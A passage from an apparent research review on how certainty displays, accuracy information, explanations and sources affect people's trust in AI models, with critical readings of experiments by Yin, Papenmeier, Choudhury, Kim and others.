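The effects in these experiments were clearest when a number showed the model's certainty in its answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used such numbers, as did Rezaeian and colleagues and *Why not both?*. Chanda and colleagues instead used verbal labels for individual features.

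Certainty may also affect trust more when people can compare high and low figures. In all three studies with clear effects, each participant saw both. Rechkemmer and Yin gave each participant a model with only one level of certainty, which could explain why certainty had so little effect on how often people followed the model. Both explanations are plausible but unproven, because the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and measures of trust.

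People's ability to adjust their trust to a model's certainty also varied with their skills in maths and logic in a study by Suresh and colleagues, cited by Rechkemmer and Yin. Probabilities can also be unhelpful when the case is ambiguous. When Barbosa and colleagues showed people the probabilities that a model assigned to different animals in unclear photographs, this did not significantly help them decide when to trust the model, and sometimes made them more sceptical.

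### Do people notice good calibration?

In two experiments, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*) found no sign that better-calibrated certainty figures earn more trust. In the first, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people playing loan officers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Each person judged 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

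The original model's probabilities were wrong by an average of about nine percentage points for rain and six for loans. Recalibration reduced both errors to less than one point, but people did not report significantly more trust in the recalibrated model. They reported noticeably less trust only in a version with random outcomes unrelated to the forecasts.

Participants may have been unable to see the improvement. When a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 predictions at 80% certainty, the share that come true typically varies by about nine percentage points by chance. This is as large as the error that recalibration removed from the rain forecasts. The experiments therefore show that people don't notice a moderate improvement in calibration over 20 cases, but they might notice it after months of use.

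Recalibration also made little difference to what people did. Their actions followed the predictions more closely only after Nizri and colleagues made a second adjustment based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky decisions. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. The researchers used this formula, in which p is the stated probability and w(p) is how likely the event feels:

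w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ sets the strength of the distortion, and the researchers used 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. With this value, a stated probability of 90% feels like 79%, and 10% feels like about 17%. The adjustment reverses the distortion. If the true chance is 79%, the screen shows 90% or slightly more so that people perceive it as 79%.

In both experiments, the correlation between predictions and actions was significantly higher with this adjustment than with ordinary calibrated figures, but reported trust still did not change. The adjusted figures are no longer calibrated. Events marked 90% happen less than 80% of the time, so the figures would mislead anyone who took them literally or used them in a calculation.

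People made more accurate decisions with an AI that appeared more confident than it should have been, according to a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Nizri and colleagues. Exaggerated confidence can help when people give good advice too little weight, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, but it would do harm where they already rely on the AI too much.

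### Certainty in words

A language model's wording can convey certainty even when the model displays no number. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' certainty about their answers with people's confidence in those answers. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's certainty, people's confidence came closer to that certainty.

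The way a model words its doubt can affect how much people rely on its answers. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (not the Kim and colleagues who reviewed 73 papers), people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The two phrases express similar doubt, but the first makes clear that the doubt is about this answer.

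People also disagree about what "confidence" means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about possible ways to display it. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

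In the main experiment, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers had no confidence indicator or only sources. The others showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence, such as a statement that plant experts agree.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference was only about 0.16 standard deviations and did not vary significantly between the formats. The low-confidence average was still well above the midpoint of 3, so people tended to think the answer was accurate, even though a figure of 30%, taken literally, meant it was probably wrong. The effect may be weak partly because each person saw only one answer and had no other to compare it with.

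Labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees said they preferred percentages. The kind of indicator no longer affected trust significantly once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust then rose by an average of 0.45 points for correct answers and fell by an average of 1.42 for wrong ones.

Warren and colleagues report that trust fell more when a wrong answer was shown with high confidence, and they therefore recommend cautious indicators. But people who saw high confidence generally started with a more favourable view of the chatbot, so the larger drop does not show that they ended up trusting it less than people who saw the same error with low confidence.

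A single label may also be too crude for a long answer that is right in some places and wrong in others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three levels of detail in showing uncertainty with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

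| Uncertainty shown for | Confidence in the model's answer (1–5) | Agreement with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.58 | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 3.50 | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 3.44 | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 3.62 | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Neither people's confidence in the model's answers nor their trust in the model at the end differed significantly between the groups. None of the displays significantly widened the gap between people's confidence in correct answers and their confidence in wrong ones, an improvement that similar averages could have hidden. None made people's final answers more accurate either.

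The displays did change people's behaviour and self-confidence. People who saw a score for each step became less sure of their own answers. They also made fewer web searches and clicked on the model's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram helped people judge the answer without outside sources. If so, it gave them a false sense of security, since they were no better at answering the questions.

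The same paper reports conflicting results on whether the diagram increased confidence in the model. In the main analysis, average confidence was 3.58 without uncertainty information and 3.44 with the diagram. A later analysis appears to show an increase, from 3.24 to 3.52.

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, even though the shading was meant to draw attention to doubt. This is possibly because the shading showed how likely the model was to produce each word, not how likely each statement was to be true. A medically wrong answer can be made up of likely words, so it may have little red shading and look reliable. The other two displays used scores that the model generated when prompted to rate its own certainty. The groups may therefore have differed because of the type of score or the design of the display, not only because of the level of detail.

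## Does trust follow how well the model performs?

People generally trust accurate models more than inaccurate ones. A model's stated accuracy affects their trust at first, but much less once they have seen its results themselves. Most of the studies below measure trust in the system, and several also count how often people follow its advice.

In a meta-analysis of chatbots and similar products, Zhang and colleagues found that trust correlated with performance (r = 0.430, about 18% shared variance). This correlation may partly reflect the fact that people rated both on the same questionnaire. Experiments avoid that problem when the researchers set the model's accuracy themselves.

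### The accuracy people are told

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out data, which are cases they didn't use to train it. Its accuracy in use may be higher or lower, because the new cases can differ from the test cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how much the accuracy measured on held-out data affects people's trust. Their three preregistered experiments included no explanations, so they show the effect of performance alone.

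In the first experiment, 1,994 people in the United States did the speed-dating task that Rechkemmer and Yin later used. They made predictions about 40 real dates, and after each prediction they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some participants heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others learned that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. Each figure was a real model's accuracy, but all the models gave the same answers for these 40 dates, so differences in the answers could not explain any effect of the figure on trust.

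Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% in every group. At the end, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model before and after seeing these scores.

| Share of variance that stated accuracy explained | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Switching to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
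| Agreeing with the model in the final answer | 3.6% | 0.7% |

All six effects are statistically significant. Before the feedback, stated accuracy mattered about as much as explainability does in Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis (just under 4%). Participants gave both trust ratings after learning the model's score, so the rating for the first half depends on memory. The counts of switching don't rely on memory, and they show the same decline.

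Before the feedback, participants who saw a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more than those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure, with little difference within either group. Half of the participants could earn ten cents for each correct answer, up to $4 on top of a $1.50 fee, but this made no detectable difference to their trust in the model. These sums are too small to show much about how money would affect the trust of a doctor or a loan officer.

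Stated accuracy also matters when people choose between models. In a study by Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, which Yin and colleagues cite, people compared pairs of imaginary models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. They paid most attention to the size of a model's training data, who made the model and its stated accuracy, and less to whether its workings were transparent.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* suggests that performance figures don't always help. The study compared three versions of an AI's advice. The first listed the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values beside those of a rapid throat test. The second charted how four signs, such as pus and redness, had influenced the diagnosis, and the third showed similar and contrasting cases.

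| What 121 clinicians used | Average trust | Strep cases they identified | Negative cases they sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score (the clinical checklist) | 4.95 | 10% | 30% |
| AI with performance figures | 4.65 | 62% | 45% |
| AI with a chart of signs | 4.62 | 60% | 51% |
| AI with example cases | 4.82 | 62% | 40% |

The first two rows compare different tools, so they don't show that performance figures reduce trust. The 4.95 is for a tool that clinicians already know and professional bodies endorse. Trust in the AI was just as low with the chart of signs, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). No group saw the AI's diagnosis on its own, so the study can't show whether the figures raised or lowered trust compared with having none.

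Clinicians in this study trusted the AI less than the Centor score, a checklist, even though the AI was right about every case and they missed nine out of ten strep infections with the checklist. Nobody had told them how well either tool performed. The comparison also favors the AI, because each clinician saw only two positive cases with each tool. In those cases the Centor score put the likelihood of strep at just 11–17%, which a clinician could reasonably take as a "no".

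### The accuracy people see

Yin and colleagues' second experiment, with 757 people, tested what happens when a model does much better or worse than its stated accuracy. The researchers told participants that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and it then got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. People who saw a perfect score still followed the "90%" model more than the "60%" one, but the stated accuracy made no significant difference to those who saw a score of 55%.

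Participants had good reason to disregard the 90% figure, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right only about once in 17,000 attempts. There was equally good reason to disregard the 60% figure when the model got all 20 right, which a model with that accuracy would do only about once in 27,000 attempts. Yet people who saw this happen still trusted the model less because of the low figure. People may disregard a stated accuracy more readily when the model performs worse than stated than when it performs better.

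The third experiment, with 1,042 participants and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, gives some reason to doubt this. The stated accuracy still affected trust after people had seen the model score only 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect the wider gap between the two stated accuracies made the effect easier to detect.

The third experiment was designed mainly to isolate the effect of observed accuracy. The model scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half, depending on the group, and then gave everyone the same answers in the second half. People who had seen a higher score followed the model more in the second half and reported more trust in it, regardless of the accuracy they had been told at the start. Because participants were randomly assigned to the scores they saw, this is strong evidence that observed accuracy affects trust.

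The "observed" accuracy was in effect a second stated accuracy, based on cases the participants had worked on. They saw the model's score for 20 cases on a screen but never learned whether it was right about a particular date. Outside an experiment, people rarely get such a summary and have to form an impression from the outcomes they happen to learn about. They may also judge too early, since a score over 20 cases varies a good deal by chance.

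### Accuracy and explanations together

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied both accuracy and explanations in one experiment. Participants imagined that they managed a company's social media account and had to find offensive tweets. They labelled 15 tweets alone, then again with a model's answers beside them, so they could compare its answers with their own on each tweet, without a score.

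One model was right 97% of the time and another 76%. A third was right 3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. For each model, some participants saw no explanation and others saw four highlighted words in each tweet. These were either the words that had most influenced the model or words picked at random.

The researchers checked the fidelity of these explanations by giving each model only the four highlighted words. With the influential words, the models gave the same answer as for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time. With random words, the answers matched 72–77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

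After excluding people who failed an attention check or didn't finish, Papenmeier and colleagues were left with 286 participants, about 32 per combination. They measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire.

| Average trust | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right 97% of the time | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Model right 76% of the time | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
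| Model right 3% of the time | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than explanations and that people trust a system most without explanations. The table only partly supports each conclusion. Trust was highest without highlights for the 97% model, but faithful highlights made no difference for the 76% model, and nothing made much difference for the 3% model.

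Accuracy has the larger effect mainly because of the 3% model, which nobody would put into use. Without highlights, trust fell by 0.4 points (about 0.8 standard deviations) when accuracy dropped from 97% to 76%, a range that a real product might fall within. Bad explanations, in the form of random highlights, reduced trust in the 76% model by the same amount.

The questionnaire may also understate the effect of accuracy. Some of its items cover the system's developers, familiarity with automated systems and a person's general tendency to trust, none of which should change much after 15 tweets.

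Even the faithful highlights reduced trust in the best model. Papenmeier and colleagues think this happened because the model relied on statistical associations, so the words most informative to it were often not the ones a person would have chosen. Participants who agreed with nearly all of the model's answers could still disagree with its highlights.

People's behaviour did not match their trust ratings. When the 97% accurate model made a mistake, participants who had first labelled the tweet correctly switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. The group without highlights switched least often but reported the most trust. However, the model made so few mistakes that each participant had only about one chance to switch to a wrong answer, so each percentage is based on about 30 decisions at most. Papenmeier and colleagues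 call the behavioural results ambiguous and recommend testing the measure further.

### Mistakes and repeated use

Some earlier research suggests that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans. This reaction is called algorithm aversion. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Mary Dzindolet's team and by Berkeley Dietvorst's team that found it.

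In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, participants agreed with the model more often after learning that it had been wrong in four of 20 cases. This happened in all ten groups, including those who had expected 95% accuracy and saw 80%. The feedback screen probably explains the increase, because it also showed participants their own score, and all but 68 of the 1,994 had done worse than the model. Without that comparison, a model that was wrong a fifth of the time would probably have looked less reliable.

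An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues supports this interpretation. It covered 176 people who had scored higher than the model's stated accuracy but lower than its observed accuracy. After the feedback, they tended to follow the model more, whereas they should have trusted it less if they were comparing themselves with the stated figure. The exception was a group in the second experiment who had heard 90%, saw 55%, and scored below 55% themselves. They did not follow the model significantly more afterwards, so a large disappointment may cancel out the favourable comparison.

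Over a longer series of cases, trust seems to settle at a level that reflects accuracy. In a study by Kun Yu and colleagues, summarised by Yin and colleagues, people looked for faulty items on a simulated production line with help from an automated system. Nobody told them how accurate the system was, but they worked it out from feedback, and their trust stabilised at a level that correlated with its accuracy. Failures affected trust more than successes did. If one failure lowered trust as much as four successes raised it, for example, people would gain no trust in a system that was right 80% of the time, however long they used it.

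The order of a system's mistakes mattered less than one might expect in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). The 153 participants checked 90 images in which a system had supposedly marked every human face. The researchers had drawn the marks by hand, with errors in 18 images. Accuracy rose from 70% in the first 30 images to 90% in the last 30 for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

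Participants clearly noticed these changes, but their final trust did not differ significantly between the three patterns. Average accuracy was 80% for everyone, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of accuracy on trust. It fits the idea that people judge a system by its whole record, in which case trust can recover from a poor start. But Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust only once, after about 15 minutes, so they could not follow any recovery. With about 50 people for each pattern, they could also have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

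Asking people to correct the system did reduce their trust. Half of the participants removed wrong marks and added missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections. The others only said whether the system had marked each image correctly. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate, and their trust was about 0.45 standard deviations lower, even when the system appeared to improve in response.

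Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error takes effort and makes the error more memorable, whereas people move on quickly from a correct answer. If so, making corrections lowered perceived accuracy, and trust fell with it, even though observed accuracy stayed the same. The link between perceived accuracy and trust is hard to test here because participants rated their trust partly by whether the system "performs reliably", which is close to rating its accuracy.

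This result seems to conflict with another finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers. The results may differ because Honeycutt and colleagues' participants had to fix every mistake, which is a chore and doesn't give people the control that comes with choosing when to overrule a system. Being able to correct a system can also make people more willing to use it without making them trust it more.

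### Knowing when the model is right

A model's average performance doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue that users most need to know which ones are. They start from the idea that when people have something to lose, they trust in order to anticipate how someone or something will behave. In their view, trusting that a model is correct means being able to tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. An explanation that shows where the errors are can therefore increase trust without any change in the model's accuracy.

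Suppose a credit-scoring model is right about 50 of 100 loan applicants, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer then discovers that it is right about 45 of the 50 applicants with salaried jobs but only five of the 50 who are self-employed. If the officer accepted the model's answers for the first group and reversed them for the second, the officer would be right about 90 of the 100 applicants, even though the model is no more accurate than before. Well-calibrated certainty figures can help in the same way, by separating the safer answers from the riskier ones.

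High average accuracy makes a model's behaviour easy to anticipate. If a model is right 99% of the time, a user who expects it to be right every time will seldom be wrong. The argument for distinguishing accuracy from anticipation is stronger for a model of middling accuracy, because the user can't know from the average which cases it will get right.

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted trust, which is trust caused by the model's real ability to do what the user expects. They propose testing for it by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. Yin and colleagues' third experiment comes close to this by giving different groups different levels of accuracy, which did affect trust. A stated accuracy can also support warranted trust, but only if it is reported honestly and the test cases resemble the ones the user will face.

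Jacovi and colleagues add that an explanation can build warranted trust only if users understand the model's real reasoning and consider it sensible. This could explain why faithful highlights did not help in the tweet experiment. The highlights showed the words the model used, but participants may not have seen them as good reasons.

The model that was right 3% of the time is an awkward case for the argument. There were only two possible answers, so users could reverse its output, which made it as useful as the model that was right 97% of the time. Yet participants rated it much less predictable (about 2.0 compared with 3.0). Perhaps they took "predictable" to mean "dependable". Jacovi and colleagues could reply that low trust was appropriate, since they count expecting a model to fail as warranted distrust. But few participants seem to have recognised that they could use the model's consistent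 errors.

### A test of the argument

Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, tested whether telling people where a model is weak helps them adjust their trust. They adapted the flanker task, in which people identify the middle letter in a row of distracting ones. In their version, 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States mostly watched a simulated model do the task. Participants saw a letter, S or H, and then the model's answer, while the researchers recorded electrical activity in their brains. After each block of 160 trials, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 for each letter and overall.

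| Block | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the better letter | Accuracy on the worse letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, low | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Biased, low | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Balanced, high | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Biased, high | 90% | 95% | 85% |

Everyone watched all four blocks. Before the biased ones, half of the participants learned which letter the model handled better.

Trust was clearly higher in the 90% blocks than in the 60% blocks. In the biased 60% block, people also trusted the model significantly more on the letter it performed better on, although the paper's discussion says at one point that the ratings did not distinguish between the letters. In the biased 90% block, where the gap between letters was only ten percentage points, trust was about the same for both. Advance information did not significantly change the ratings in either biased block.

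The brain recordings match the ratings. About half a second after the model's answer, errors produced a stronger response than correct answers, and the response was larger in the 90% blocks, where errors were rarer. Forewarning participants did not weaken it. Stites and colleagues conclude that people form their expectations of a model by watching it. They also conclude that their results do not support the prediction they draw from Jacovi and colleagues. Similarly, in an earlier flanker study by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, participants heard that either experts or novices had built a model, but their trust depended only on how it performed.

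In one block, people whose brains responded less to errors reported more trust (r = −0.486). Stites and colleagues tested 12 correlations but appear to have corrected this one's p-value of 0.032 for only two tests. Correcting for all 12 would raise it to about 0.19, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is a weak test of the argument from anticipation. With 12 people in each group, it was likely to detect an effect of the information only if that effect was very large, around 1.2 standard deviations. The information was also largely redundant, because participants saw the right letter and the model's answer side by side 160 times. Those who were not told about the bias could discover it themselves. The ratings in the biased 60% block suggest that they did, which is what Jacovi and colleagues would expect of people who can see a pattern in the errors.

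A more direct test would measure whether people trust a model more overall when its errors follow a pattern but its average accuracy stays the same. Stites and colleagues could have tested this by comparing their biased and balanced 60% blocks, but they analysed the two separately.

The bias would also have been hard to use in a real decision. The model's accuracy depends on which letter is shown, and a user who can see the letter doesn't need the model. Suppose a user sees only the model's answers in the biased 60% block, and S is the better letter. The model answers S 112 times and is right 64 times, or 57%. It answers H 48 times and is right 32 times, or 67%. The user should therefore trust the model less when it answers with its "better" letter. Saying "this model is better at S" compares its recall for the two letters, but users need to know how often each answer is right.

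Participants also had nothing to lose, since they made no decisions with the model's answers. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as requiring risk, so the ratings may reflect little more than how accurate the model looked. This could give direct observation more influence on the ratings than advance information. Advance information matters more when people must decide whether to act on an answer before they learn if it is right.

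Broader evidence gives more support for informing users. Stites and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues that found transparency, a wider category than performance information, had positive effects on trust and effective reliance. It also found signs that transparency can make people rely too much on a system when it is wrong.

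## Do people trust correct answers more than wrong ones?

People usually trust correct answers more than wrong ones, but the gap is often small, and on hard questions they may follow wrong answers more than correct ones. Only a few of the experiments below measure how much people trust each output. The rest measure whether people believe an output or act on it, and almost none measure trust in the explanation.

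### How can correctness affect trust?

Users seldom know whether a particular answer is right, even if they know the model's average accuracy, so correctness can affect their trust only through signs they can notice. A wrong answer may look implausible, contradict what users already know or fail a check against another source. If they find out only later that it was wrong, it is too late to affect their trust in that answer, but it can change how they see the next one.

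Prior knowledge matters a great deal. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, trust was 2.75 points higher when clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis. Suppose trust depended only on this agreement, and a clinician choosing between two diagnoses was right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI was. The clinician would agree with 70% of the AI's correct diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones, so average trust would be 1.1 points higher for the correct ones (0.4 × 2.75). More generally:

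trust gap = (2u − 1) × d

Here u is the user's own accuracy and d is how much agreement raises trust. Users who are right half the time would trust right and wrong answers equally. If a question misled users so often that they were right only 40% of the time, they would trust wrong answers 0.55 points more than right ones.

### Clinicians' trust in right and wrong advice

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) directly compared trust in right and wrong advice. Fifty-nine registered nurses and nine physicians each read 21 vignettes (short descriptions of fictional patients). A language model had written a diagnosis and recommendation for each. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a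 7-point trust score that combined trust, transparency and likelihood of acting on the advice. After rating it, they learned whether it was correct and gained or lost ten points for their decision.

Participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than correct ones (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. The gap was clear in both series of vignettes, each of which was shown to half of the participants.

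Feedback on earlier cases can't fully explain this gap. In both series, the first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. In one series, average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth vignette to 3.56 on the fifth, before participants had seen the AI fail in the main task. Something about the case or the recommendation must have made them doubtful. Even so, 16 of the 34 people in that series accepted the fifth recommendation.

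Over the whole experiment, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). In one series, which had a limit of 45 seconds per vignette, the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. Excluding these decisions, the rates are 52% and 13%. Participants made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with the 52% they would have achieved by rejecting every recommendation.

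In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants trusted wrong advice less than correct advice but did not strongly distrust it. For a nurse with up to ten years' experience and an easy case, the researchers' statistical model puts trust at about 4.8 for a correct recommendation and 4.0 for a wrong one, where 4 is the middle of the scale. The researchers conclude that lower trust in wrong advice doesn't necessarily lead people to reject it, but it is not surprising that people accept about half of the advice they feel neutral about.

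Correctness was also more strongly related to whether participants accepted the advice than to how much they trusted it. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.35 between correctness and acceptance, and about 0.21 between correctness and trust. The comparison is rough because the trust figure adjusts for other factors, such as difficulty. Still, it gives no reason to think that participants recognised bad advice but followed it anyway.

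### Difficulty and willingness to use AI

Participants also rated how hard each case would be to diagnose without AI. Trust was 0.474 points lower on cases they rated as at least moderately difficult (95% interval 0.301 to 0.648). Difficulty may have made them unsure about the advice, but strange advice could also have made a case seem harder, since they rated trust and difficulty on the same screen.

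People who said beforehand that they wanted to use AI in their clinical practice reported more trust. Each extra point on the five-point intention scale was associated with 0.391 points more trust (0.110 to 0.672). This relation was clear in the series with the time limit (0.619, 0.205 to 1.033) but not in the other series (0.236, −0.163 to 0.634). However, the intervals overlap so much that the difference between the series could easily be due to chance.

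Initial general trust in AI had no clear relation to trust in the recommendations (0.072, interval −0.114 to 0.259). Choudhury and colleagues suggest that wanting to use AI and trusting it may be different attitudes. But the two probably overlap a good deal, and 68 people are too few to separate their effects reliably.

A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that each vignette's advice was either correct for all participants or wrong for all of them, and the order was fixed. Some of the 0.77-point gap could therefore come from differences between the cases. The researchers also note that they relied on one physician to review the cases, which were based on a 2010 textbook, did not check participants' credentials, and tested mostly nurses on diagnoses that nurses don't usually make alone. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, and participants knew this from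 the feedback, which may have made them more suspicious of it than they would be of a real product.

### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer. These explanations usually give reasons to think the answer is correct, which may have little to do with how the model produced it, so they can have low fidelity even when every statement in them is true.

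Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affect reliance on right and wrong answers to the same questions. They wrote 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they had ChatGPT write one explanation supporting the right answer and another supporting the wrong one. The 308 participants each answered eight questions. Before each answer, they saw a response from an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half of the time. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources or both.

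| Participants who gave the same answer as the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones when no sources were shown. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Wrong answers would also look more plausible to the clinician in the example above who is right only 40% of the time.

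Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. When a response had no sources, they rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. This rating is one of the few measures here that comes close to trust in the explanation.

Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who choose to click may be more careful anyway, which could explain some of the gap. The links were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some that chatbots cite.

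Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers, but the best choice overall depends on how often the model is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, people would give more correct answers with both sources and explanations than with sources alone once the model's accuracy exceeded about 57%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly about 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. A developer of an accurate model therefore has a reason to include explanations, although users will then catch fewer of its mistakes.

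People were also more cautious when an explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not create these contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

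### Which explanations create false trust?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several types of chatbot explanations. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not easily check the answer, so they gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25, and each person judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct. They could earn $0.25 for each accurate judgement. The AI was right about four of the eight.

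One group saw only the answers. A second saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth read an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, and a fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers judged correct | Wrong answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
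| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of wrong answers among the answers that participants judged correct. In the table, it was highest among people who saw no explanation, which contradicts Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase it. The researchers suggest that this group lacked the knowledge to judge an answer without an explanation, but the other groups were formed at random from the same kind of people, so they knew no more.

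The one-sided argument was the only explanation that made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was just 3.8 percentage points. Each percentage in the middle columns comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups would have to be roughly 14 points to be statistically significant. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which is also well within the range of chance, so they are promising but need a larger test.

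The helpfulness ratings give a better reason for concern, because participants judged answers less accurately when they said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were accurate. When they said that the trace had not helped, they judged the answer correct 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were accurate. People may call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer, so this doesn't show that a helpful trace misleads them.

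In a larger experiment with simpler decisions, explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either someone's income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o made a prediction, and for three quarters of the participants it also explained the prediction in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with none. Extremely persuasive explanations worked less well, perhaps because they sounded exaggerated.

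An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests why accuracy did not improve. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so the extra reliance had no overall benefit. In the two previous experiments, explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, but in neither was the difference large enough to rule out chance. In all three experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an answer, but it remains unclear how much they help people recognise a correct one.

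### Misleading explanations and false beliefs

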